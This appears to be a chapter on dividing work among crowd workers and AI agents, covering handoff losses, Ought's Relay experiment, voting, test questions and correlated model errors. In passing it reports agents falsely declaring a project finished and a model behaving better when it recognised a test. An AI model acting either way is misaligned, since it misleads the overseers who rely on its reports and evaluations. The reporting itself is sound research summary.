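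Runaway subdivision seems to have faded as models and the software around them have improved. The automatic designs were expensive, but many of them collapsed into simple repetition instead of growing endlessly. A program can also enforce a depth limit, and a capable model can usually avoid needless steps such as finding a pen. Unnecessary division remains, as the Minecraft team shows. A system that has to assign three agents may create work for all three, just as workers who receive a form for subtasks may fill it in.

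Steps that depend on another worker's unwritten thoughts will also fail for models, since a new call receives only the text someone passes to it. Cycles can recur for the same reason if nobody passes down the list of earlier tasks. Both failures come from dividing the work, and better planning can avoid them, but a new worker cannot recover information that the planner left out.

### When a division pays for itself

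Many reported advantages of teams come from doing more work. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a model that answered only once. When the single model could answer several times and vote, the advantage disappeared or reversed in 53 of them. CrowdForge avoided a similar mistake by paying a single writer about as much as the whole group.

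Agents that all receive the same information cannot add to it by talking to each other, though talking may help them use it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore considers teams most justified when their members really differ, for example in tools, permissions or expertise. Long input is another good reason to divide a task, because a model may become less reliable as its input grows.

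Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this benefit against the loss at each hand-over. Their example is a ledger in which a model has to process every entry correctly. They assume that a fresh model fails on about 1% of entries, and that one model working through the whole ledger fails on about 5% by the 22nd entry and 19% by the 100th. Each hand-over to a new model adds about a 2% chance of failure. With these numbers, the chance of completing the ledger without an error is:

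| Entries | One model throughout | New model every five entries | New model every entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 16% | 5% |

Dividing a five-entry ledger makes the result worse. With 20 entries, handing the work over after every five is much better than not dividing it, but handing it over after every entry loses the whole benefit. The right step size depends on how much harm each hand-over does, so a plan can have too many steps even if every step is sensible.

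Anchan and Sen also measured the two drawbacks for a real model on a ledger task. They used these measurements to predict that teams handing over every five entries would start to do better on ledgers of about 10 entries. The teams did better at 20, 50 and 100 entries, and their success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions. The experiment covered one task and one model, and it included no ledgers short enough to show where teams start to do better.

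Very small steps can work when hand-overs lose almost no information. Anchan and Sen describe how Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without an error. A fresh agent handled each step, with a vote to catch mistakes. The puzzle has a known method, so nobody had to work out how to divide it, and each agent needed nothing from the previous one except the positions of the discs.

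Cooperation usually adds work. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of models worked on tasks that one model could solve alone, with each model seeing only part of the problem. The pairs did worse than the best single-model result. They lost performance while establishing what they both knew, asking for missing information, combining it and repeating reasoning their partner had already done. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents to a web development job made it more efficient at first, but each further agent helped less, while the total amount of text kept growing.

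## Work handed on without its context

The pairs of models in *The Collaboration Tax* could ask each other for missing information, but in many divided tasks the previous worker has left before the next one starts. Suppose the worker on the traffic paragraph finds the council's vehicle counts and notices that they date from the school holidays. If that worker runs out of time before writing this in the notes, the next worker will use the official figures without knowing this.

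A hand-over takes time because the new worker has to read before doing anything useful. It also loses whatever the previous worker knew but did not write down. Longer notes reduce the loss but take longer to read.

### How reading uses up a short turn

Suppose each worker has ten minutes and spends *r* of them reading, which leaves 10 − *r* for useful work. If everyone adds to the notes, *r* grows along the chain. Say that the task takes two minutes to read, and that each worker leaves notes that take another half a minute. The *n*th worker then has

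10 − 2 − 0.5(*n* − 1)

useful minutes. A job that requires 20 minutes of useful work takes three workers, and one that requires 60 takes eleven. The seventeenth worker spends the whole turn reading. By then the chain has done 68 minutes of useful work, and it cannot finish a longer job however many people join.

Workers can get around this limit by skipping some of the notes or shortening them for the next person. But then someone with little time to understand the notes has to decide what to leave out.

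### Ought's Relay experiment

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed testing this with a game called relay programming. He got the idea from Paul Christiano's writing on how to build a capable system out of many short pieces of thought. The first player would receive a hard programming problem by email and have ten minutes to write the email the second player would receive. Shlegeris expected some programming to take less than twice as long this way, because each step follows obviously from the last, but he doubted that any number of ten-minute turns would let him translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

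Ben Goldhaber ran the game, called Relay, for Ought from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, and then passed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

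In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and solved four in 48 hours of work. The organisers expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The relays compare with that as follows:

| Problem | Turns | Time at ten minutes a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
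| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved |

The players on Prize Strings took no longer than one person might have, but the chain on Pandigital Step Numbers took more than four times the longest solo estimate and still had no answer.

Limited time partly explains why only four of the 40 problems were solved. Spread evenly, 48 hours comes to 72 minutes per problem, which is less than a solo player would have needed for the hardest ones. Some relays would have ended unfinished even if hand-overs had not slowed the work.

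### A bug that outlasted 41 players

The Pandigital Step Numbers problem is to count the numbers below a certain limit that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and have neighbouring digits that differ by exactly one. The players' program recorded which digits each number contained, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The players made substantial progress on the rest, but the faulty line was still there at the end of the chain.

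To find the bug, a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program. Someone working alone could spend half an hour on that and then start looking. If it takes 15 minutes to understand a program, 41 people working in turn for ten minutes each may never start looking for the bug, unless somebody's notes make the program quicker to understand.

Notes could also make things worse. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and a few times spent the whole turn reading. Players began labeling their notes with square brackets and crossing out text so that others could see what to skip. On the problem Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, the document became so messy that some players spent their turns tidying it and writing out next steps.

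The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a specific next step. On one problem, the program needed a fast test for prime numbers. A newcomer could write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the program, so the task met Ought's standard for a self-contained subtask. "Find out why the answer is wrong" does not meet that standard, because nobody can say in advance which parts of the program the next player will need to understand.

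Relay was exploratory and had no control group of people solving the same problems alone. The players had little practice at working this way, and most worked on only a few problems. Goldhaber could not tell whether the poor results came from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. Ought switched to small, regular teams because the large pool of occasional players had caused difficulties. In separate experiments with trees of questions, Ought also came to prefer a limit of about 400 characters on the text people could pass on, because 90-second turns made them frantic.

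### Putting the context into the task

Aghayi and LaToza (2022), in *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming*, made the comparison that Relay lacked. They had 28 developers spend four hours on part of an online shop. Half worked alone in the usual way. The other half worked on microtasks in two groups of seven. In each microtask, a developer saw one function and a description of everything they needed to know about it. These developers could also ask questions and review one another's work.

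| | Working alone | Microtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first finished contribution | 164 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Features working at the end, out of 39 | 5.3 per person | 29.5 per group of seven |
| Working features per developer per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Dividing the work made each developer about 25% less productive, a much smaller loss than Relay seemed to show. Reviewers who did not know who had written the code judged the groups' code to be at least as good. But only 54% of the code that developers submitted in microtasks remained at the end, because others rewrote or deleted the rest. Developers doing microtasks also made their first contribution sooner partly because it was smaller, averaging seven lines compared with 51 for someone working alone.

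These groups did better partly because someone had already prepared the context. Aghayi and LaToza did not count the effort of designing the project for microtasks. They tested only two groups, and only on new code, not the repair of old code. A hidden bug like the one in Relay would have been a harder test. CrowdCode, an earlier system for dividing up programming described in *Microtask programming*, dealt with another part of the problem. It tracked which pieces of a program depended on each other and notified workers when one changed, so they did not have to discover the change themselves.

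When the task is writing, much of the context is in the requester's head. In *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks*, Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017) tested short, structured ways for requesters to explain what they wanted. According to 1cademy's *Study 1*, a reader's notes on the research, they tried five methods on 66 mediocre paragraphs. For the weakest paragraphs, asking the requester to name the main problem helped most. Requesters who could comment however they liked often corrected small errors without mentioning the main problem, according to the notes. For paragraphs that were already good, a little communication could do more harm than good.

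1cademy reports that requesters spent an average of 10.6 minutes using the system, about the length of one Relay turn. The finished paragraphs matched the content of what the requesters would have written, but not the style. A requester can list the points a paragraph should make, but most people would struggle to describe their own style to a stranger.

### Models that start without a memory

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the software around the model has to remove or shorten some of the text. If it clears everything, the model continues from whatever notes it left, like the next player in a relay. In a November 2025 post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

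A summary of Anthropic's post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes how some agents attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. Later agents saw how much work existed and wrongly declared the project finished. Anthropic's solution resembled the habits of Relay's players. One agent turned the project into a list of features, and others worked on one feature at a time and left notes for the next session.

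KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much such notes help. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had new agents continue from the same files. Some received only the files, and others also received notes or a full record of what the first agent had done. Compared with agents given only the files, those given the full record typically needed 57% to 59% fewer steps, and those given notes needed 20% to 46% fewer. The full record also raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points. Notes raised it by less, and the gain was statistically significant for only one of the three models tested.

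Agents without history needed the most steps when they took over after a failed test. They could see from the files that somebody had changed a line, but not which test had failed or why the change was supposed to help. A Relay player who inherited the faulty program without an explanation would have had the same difficulty.

The full record made these agents' first prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with 7,200 for the files alone. But the total text they processed during the job fell by at least half, because they repeated less work. In *T1* (2026), a wrong setting accidentally caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail, so agents continued from a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average job went from 22 turns to 30.

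### What repeated summaries lose

Neither experiment shows what happens over a long chain. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, while in the other, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. Every game's rules fit within that limit, and agents that received the complete rules nearly always did well.

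All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life, and for the other two it did worse. Liu then varied what each agent could read. The scores below, out of 5, are for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost most from handing over.

| What the next agent receives | Average score in lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
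| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the record of every life | 3.47 |
| The record of every life | 4.29 |
| Everything, because the same agent continues | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the original, so changing agents did not cause the loss. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. If a rule becomes clear only after comparing three lives, the first agent leaves out a detail it cannot explain, and the later agent that could have used the detail never sees it. The table covers the ten worst games, so it exaggerates the usual loss. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.77 in the chain and 4.41 alone.

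The chains preserved what was already in the notes. When GPT-6.1 Sol's note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time. When a rule was missing, the next note included it only 14% of the time. Wrong statements were rare, but the next agent repeated them 60% of the time and corrected them 16% of the time.

Asking agents to list in their notes what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open made almost no difference, although labels and lists had helped Relay's players. Allowing notes of 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because agents then had room for observations they did not yet understand. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that avoids part of the problem by giving each new session the summaries of all earlier sessions instead of only the latest.

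Liu based the test on a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people learned unfamiliar video games about as quickly as individuals who could play as long as they liked. This does not show that people hand work over better than models do, because the human players had two lives each, and Liu's agents faced a new layout every time, so the agents could not simply pass on a winning route.

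### When the history gets in the way

More context does not always help. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a weak model started 500 programming tasks and a stronger one took over partway. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol.

| | Claude pair, tasks solved | GPT pair, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 61% | 59% |
| Stronger model continues with the full history | 69% | 68% |
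| Stronger model continues with only the code | 72% | 80% |
| Stronger model alone from the start | 79% | 84% |

The stronger models did better without the history, perhaps because it led them into the weaker model's mistakes. For the Claude pair, throwing the unfinished work away and starting again cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted work, compared with $1.61 for continuing with the full history. But when the weaker model took over from the stronger one, removing the history lowered the share of tasks solved from 66% to 61% for the Claude pair and from 81% to 75% for the GPT pair.

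A model's own early work can mislead it, as in Sinha and colleagues' adding test. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 models one message at a time. The models scored on average 39% lower than when they received everything at once. They tended to guess missing details, propose a solution too early and keep relying on it after new information arrived. These models are now old, so the drop may be smaller for newer ones.

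### What faster reading and longer turns can fix

In the simple model of a relay, a chain of ten-minute turns can do at most 68 minutes of useful work. If workers read ten times as fast, that limit rises to about 16 hours. Doubling the turn to 20 minutes at the original reading speed raises it to about five and a half hours, or just under three if workers also leave twice as many notes. Language models read far more than ten times as fast as people, so few of them will spend a whole turn reading ten pages.

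Longer turns also mean fewer hand-overs. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 started wrapping up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so engineers regularly cleared its context and started a new agent from notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so the engineers let it work through a whole project in one session while the software summarised older text.

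But those summaries are still hand-overs, and models recall information less accurately as their context window fills, which Anthropic calls context rot. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents that ran for tens of hours became less active after the first few hours and often got stuck in loops, even though the software summarised their history. It helped to restart them every hour, with a warning five minutes beforehand so they could update their notes.

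Working faster or having a longer turn doesn't recover an observation that nobody wrote down. Software can easily keep the full record and show it to whoever writes the next note, as Liu recommends. But the record would soon become too long for people to read in ten-minute turns.

Stronger models lose less at each hand-over, but still lose something. In Liu's games, the notes failed to pass on 19% of what GPT-6 Astra learned from experience, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra lost almost nothing in games it could work out within two lives. Its losses came in the harder games, many of which the weaker models could not work out even when they remembered everything.

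## Quality control by voting, test questions and worker ratings

Later workers often repeat the mistakes they inherit, as Liu's agents did, so requesters try to catch wrong answers before anyone builds on them. Requesters can give the same microtask to several people and combine the answers, which researchers call ensembling. They can also test workers with questions that have known answers, or hire only workers with good records.

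### How a majority vote works

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each worker is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of three workers is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%.

With five workers, at least three must be right:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 83.7%.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right.

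Voting lowers accuracy on a misleading question. If each worker has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. Workers who average 70% accuracy over a whole job may still face many such questions.

Voting also helps less when workers make the same mistakes. Suppose the five workers all give the same answer on half the questions, perhaps because they look it up on the same website. On those questions the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single worker. On the rest it is right 83.7% of the time, so overall accuracy is 76.8%. Adding more workers could not raise this above 85%, because voting does not improve accuracy on the shared half.

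Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if workers err independently and 1 if they always err together. *N* votes then carry about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, five votes are worth 2.3, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.4. This figure does not directly predict how often the majority will be right, but it shows how quickly extra voters stop adding anything.

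### How many test questions a requester needs

To use test questions, a requester labels some items by hand, mixes them in with the real ones and counts how many each worker gets right. The score is a fair estimate of the worker's accuracy if the test questions are about as hard as the real ones and the worker cannot tell them apart.

A small number of questions gives a rough estimate. If a worker's true accuracy is *p*, the score on *n* questions typically misses it by about

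√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a worker who is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the test score is 13 percentage points with ten questions and 6 with fifty. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of automatically written picture captions, reports that workers on the platform CrowdFlower had to get at least 70% of the test questions right. The table shows how often workers would pass if each question had two possible answers.

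| Worker's true accuracy | Passes with 10 questions | Passes with 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 17% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 38% | 10% |
| 80% | 88% | 97% |

With ten test questions, one guesser in six passes and one good worker in eight fails. But fifty questions are a lot for someone who will label only a hundred items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb, worked out for tasks such as estimating prices, that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker gives. A worker who gives 2,500 labels would get fifty test questions, but one who gives 100 would get only ten, so people who label few items remain hard to assess.

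Hiring fewer workers can produce more accurate labels if their quality is more certain. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers who had each answered ten test questions. Selection that accounted for the uncertainty in their scores always resulted in fewer than ten workers being hired, and the labels were more accurate than with a method that spent the whole budget.

### How workers recognise a test

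Workers can recognise test questions because they repeat and ordinary items do not. If a requester has 20 test questions and puts a random one on each page, a worker who has done six pages has a 56% chance of having seen at least one of them twice. The worker then knows to answer that item carefully. Workers can also tell one another which items are test questions.

CrowdFlower never showed a worker the same test question twice, so workers had to stop when they ran out of test questions. The *SemStyle* researchers added test questions from items on which three workers had agreed. This is inexpensive, but such items are probably easier than average, and if the three workers shared a mistake, later workers who answer correctly are marked wrong. The researchers also revised or removed original test questions that workers consistently missed.

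### Approval ratings and workers who help each other

An approval rating lets a requester use other requesters' experience of a worker. Past work is a useful guide to future work, since Hata and colleagues found that workers' accuracy hardly changed over months. But the rating is informative only if requesters reject bad work, and researchers on Prolific approved almost everything.

A rating is also tied to an account, which the person doing the work may not own. For *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Ali and colleagues interviewed 118 workers in India and surveyed workers there and in the United States. One student could not open a Mechanical Turk account because his identity papers showed an old address. He used a stranger's account and gave the owner 20% of his earnings, so requesters saw the account's record instead of his own.

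Gray and colleagues found that workers were much less isolated than requesters tend to assume. They posted a short task asking people to mark their location on a map. Of the 4,856 responses, 41% came from workers who had found the task through a forum and 36% from workers who had found it by searching the site. In the survey, about 10% of workers said they typically asked a forum or a friend when they did not understand the instructions. One married couple passed tasks to each other so that the husband did the visual ones and the wife did those that depended on language.

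This kind of help may improve individual answers but make a vote less useful. A single forum explanation can correct a misunderstanding for dozens of people, or mislead them all. Gray and colleagues warn that correlated answers can skew a majority vote, but they did not measure how often people share answers. Most of the collaboration they describe was about finding good tasks and getting paid, which does not affect the answers.

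### Weighting workers without knowing the answers

A simple majority vote counts careful and careless workers equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to give accurate workers more weight without test questions. They were interested in patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their method starts from rough guesses at the answers, uses them to estimate how accurate each person is, and then uses those estimates to improve the answers.

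Suppose five workers say whether each of seven photographs contains a dog.

| Photo | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

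A simplified version of the algorithm, with one accuracy for each worker, goes as follows:

1. Take the majority answers as a first guess.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy from that guess. A and B agree with the majority on six photos out of seven (86%), and C, D and E on five (71%).
3. Work out how likely each answer is, given those accuracies. If photo 7 has no dog, A and B are right and the others wrong, which has probability (6/7)² × (2/7)³. If it has a dog, the probability is (1/7)² × (5/7)³. The ratio is 288 to 125, so if both answers were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 70% chance that the photo has no dog.
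4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each answer in proportion to its probability. A and B rise to 95%, and the other three fall to 61%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle. On the next round, the chance that photo 7 has no dog is already 99%.

The answer from two workers now wins over the answer from the other three. The full algorithm also estimates each worker's error rate separately for each true answer. This helps with a worker who spots every dog but also mistakes foxes for dogs, because that worker's "no" is more reliable than their "yes".

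The 99% is far too high for a table of seven photos, and it assumes that the workers make errors independently. If A and B had agreed on their answers by phone, the table could look the same. The algorithm would still treat their agreement as evidence of skill and overrule three people who had worked alone. Test questions would help because they compare each worker's answers with known answers instead of with other workers' answers.

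### What a full set of controls achieved

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, used nearly all of these controls at once. Their workers classified 3,177 pieces of text from scientific abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. Workers had to live in the United States, have at least 3,000 approved microtasks and a 98% approval rating, and pass a paid trial. The researchers posted the abstracts in four batches of 50. After each batch, they compared workers' labels with one researcher's labels for ten abstracts, inspected the work of those with the most suspicious statistics, and barred the worst workers from later batches.

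The researchers recruited 415 people and collected 20 labels for each piece of text through each of two page designs. They combined the labels in eight ways, including majority vote and Dawid-Skene. The best result was 81.5% accuracy, while OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reached 83.6% alone. Adding GPT-4's label to the crowd's raised the best result to 87.5%. The crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Adding forty more labels from similar workers might not have improved accuracy as much.

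### Working alone or improving earlier answers

A requester can show each worker the previous answer and ask for a better one, instead of having people work separately and then vote. Little (2011) compared the two methods in *Programming with Human Computation* using TurKit, a toolkit he built for writing programs that use Mechanical Turk workers.

In the first experiment, workers described 30 photographs for people who could not see them. For each photo, six people wrote descriptions alone, and six others each improved the best description so far. In both arrangements, groups of five voters chose between versions, so voting on a photo cost 25 cents and writing cost 12. Other workers rated the final descriptions 7.9 out of 10 when people had built on earlier ones and 7.4 when they had worked alone (*p* = 0.04). The improved descriptions were also longer (336 characters compared with 241),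 which was enough to explain the difference in ratings.

In the second experiment, workers suggested names for six invented companies. Names from workers who could see earlier suggestions got slightly better ratings on average than names from those working alone, 6.4 compared with 6.2. But people working alone produced the best name for four of the six companies. When the first person to name an online chat company used "chat" in all five suggestions, the next two people did the same. A requester who needs one excellent name benefits from variety, even if variety also produces more bad names.

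In the third experiment, 16 workers in each arrangement tried to read each of 12 blurred passages. The share of words read correctly was 65% when workers built on earlier guesses and 62% when they worked alone, which was not a significant difference. One chain of guesses got stuck at 30%. Its passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but early workers misread this as an invitation to ask for anything they needed. The wrong words made sense together, so later workers fitted their own guesses around them. Several people who saw the same passage without earlier guesses read it almost perfectly.

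One worker complained that the filled-in words made it hard to see anything else. Little suggests starting several separate chains and continuing only the best one, or hiding some of the earlier guesses. Either would keep workers partly independent at the start, when a bad guess does the most harm. Showing earlier work seems safest when the next person can easily add something useful, as with a description, and riskiest when each part of the answer depends on the others.

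### Why voting suits short answers better than essays

Voting requires answers that match. *Crowdsourcing Control* (2012) notes that quality control designed for multiple-choice questions does not transfer easily to open-ended ones, such as finding a chief executive's mobile number, because nobody can list the possible answers in advance. Phone numbers can still match exactly, and two people who independently find the same ten digits are probably right because there are so many possible wrong numbers.

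Two essays never match, so counting matching answers would give every essay one vote. The requester has to hire new people to choose between the essays, and the result depends on how well those people judge. Turkomatic's votes on plans had the same problem. Choosing a winner also discards anything good in the losing versions, whereas CrowdForge's workers could keep the good parts of different outlines by merging them.

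When workers vote on an essay one claim at a time, the claims they accept can contradict each other. Suppose three workers agree that a town should close its main street only if shops would gain and nearby streets could take the traffic.

| Worker | Would shops gain? | Could nearby streets cope? | Close the street? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
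| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each worker's votes are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Somebody has to judge the whole argument to decide which votes count.

### Voting among copies of one model

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. Voting over several runs removes some of its mistakes. Suppose two models are both 70% accurate. The first has a 70% chance of being right on every question, while the second is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Voting over many runs brings the first model's accuracy close to 100% but leaves the second's at 70%.

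Real models are somewhere in between. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, the accuracy of such a vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among many answers. If a model reaches the right number on 40% of its attempts at a maths problem and spreads the rest over ten wrong numbers, the right number should win easily.

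*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to make errors less alike on competition mathematics by telling each copy of the model to approach the problem differently, for example by starting from small cases or working backwards. The instructions did not help. With an error correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

### Different models with the same mistakes

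Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

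Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also tend to choose those. But the study also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. A requester who picks the best model from each company to vote may therefore get models that fail on the same questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a majority vote among models. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have reached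 about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Weighting the votes did not solve the problem. Dawid-Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below a simple majority vote, as we would expect from an algorithm that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Across four sets of questions, neither Dawid-Skene nor weighting models by their known accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual vote and one in which the models' errors were independent.

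Kohli estimates that ten human votes on the same kinds of question would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison is biased in people's favor because the right answers came from the same pool of people, and because the estimate draws human labels at random, which leaves out any effect of workers talking to each other.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes. A group of 11 that mixed strong models with small open ones was worth 3.8. The majority vote of the three strong models was still more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%, which suggests that more independent voters add little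 if they are much worse at the task.

Weaker voters can also make a majority vote less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not be used to identify which one. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

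### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well when a model's mistakes are random. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that Anchan and Sen describe. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that is right on 99.9% of moves would make about a thousand mistakes.

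Each agent was a call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now outdated model. For each move, the program collected answers from new agents until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

If a model is right with probability *p* and there is one competing wrong answer, the right one wins by a lead of *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If each vote is 70% accurate and the winning answer needs a lead of three, the right answer wins 92.7% of the time, after 6.4 votes on average. A simple majority of seven would be right 87.4% of the time. Requiring a lead works better because easy cases end after a few votes, leaving more for close ones. If each vote is 99.9% accurate, the same lead raises the chance of completing all the moves without an error from practically zero to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

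The system's success depended on errors being close to independent, so Meyerson and colleagues threw away any answer that was very long or in the wrong format. These were signs that the model had become confused, and confused answers were more likely to go wrong together. When they ran a trial of 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. During the full run, one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

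The task suits voting unusually well because each answer is short enough to match exactly and the prompt includes a method that works. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to find one, and they tested only the first. They also note that voting becomes much less efficient when each call makes several moves, since two long answers are less likely to match. If the model's most likely move had been wrong in even one position, more votes would have made that error more certain. On many questions, the most likely answer from Kohli's models was wrong, so both studies can be right.

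### Which controls are still useful with models

Blocking a bad crowd worker helps because the next person may be better. If the workers are copies of one model, the next copy has the same weaknesses, so the requester has to change the model or the prompt. Blocking is still useful in a group of different models. Kohli's panel had nine models, and removing any one of six of them made the majority vote more accurate. Discarding individual answers also works, as it did in the Hanoi puzzle, because one run of a model can make a mistake that another run would not.

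Crowd workers take care partly because low approval ratings can reduce their future earnings. A model has no earnings to protect, so ratings don't motivate it. Its past results are still evidence of how well it does a task, but they apply to one version and may not hold for the next.

Test questions serve the same purpose with models as with crowd workers, but cost much less. Testing 400 crowd workers on 50 questions each means paying for 20,000 answers, whereas testing one model just as thoroughly takes 50. Test questions can also identify the best model, which the vote on Colombian law could not do. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each model's accuracy, find mistakes that several models share and choose a voting method.

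The questions still have to stay secret because, although models do not share answers on forums, developers may train them on test questions that someone has put online. To avoid this, He and colleagues used recent papers and kept their labels offline for at least a year. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did on one task. Test questions for models should look like the real work, as they should for people.

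## Judges who see only one step of an argument

Workers can settle on a short answer by voting, but someone has to judge a long argument, which may take as long as writing it if done properly. In March 2019, Ought began to study whether people could divide the judging too, so that no judge would have to understand the whole argument.

### From dividing tasks to dividing evaluation

In earlier experiments, which Ought called factored generation, participants divided a task and solved the pieces themselves. In factored evaluation, experts answer the whole question and other people divide the work of checking the answer. For example, a participant in factored generation might have to list the nouns in a sentence, while one in factored evaluation would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to that question.

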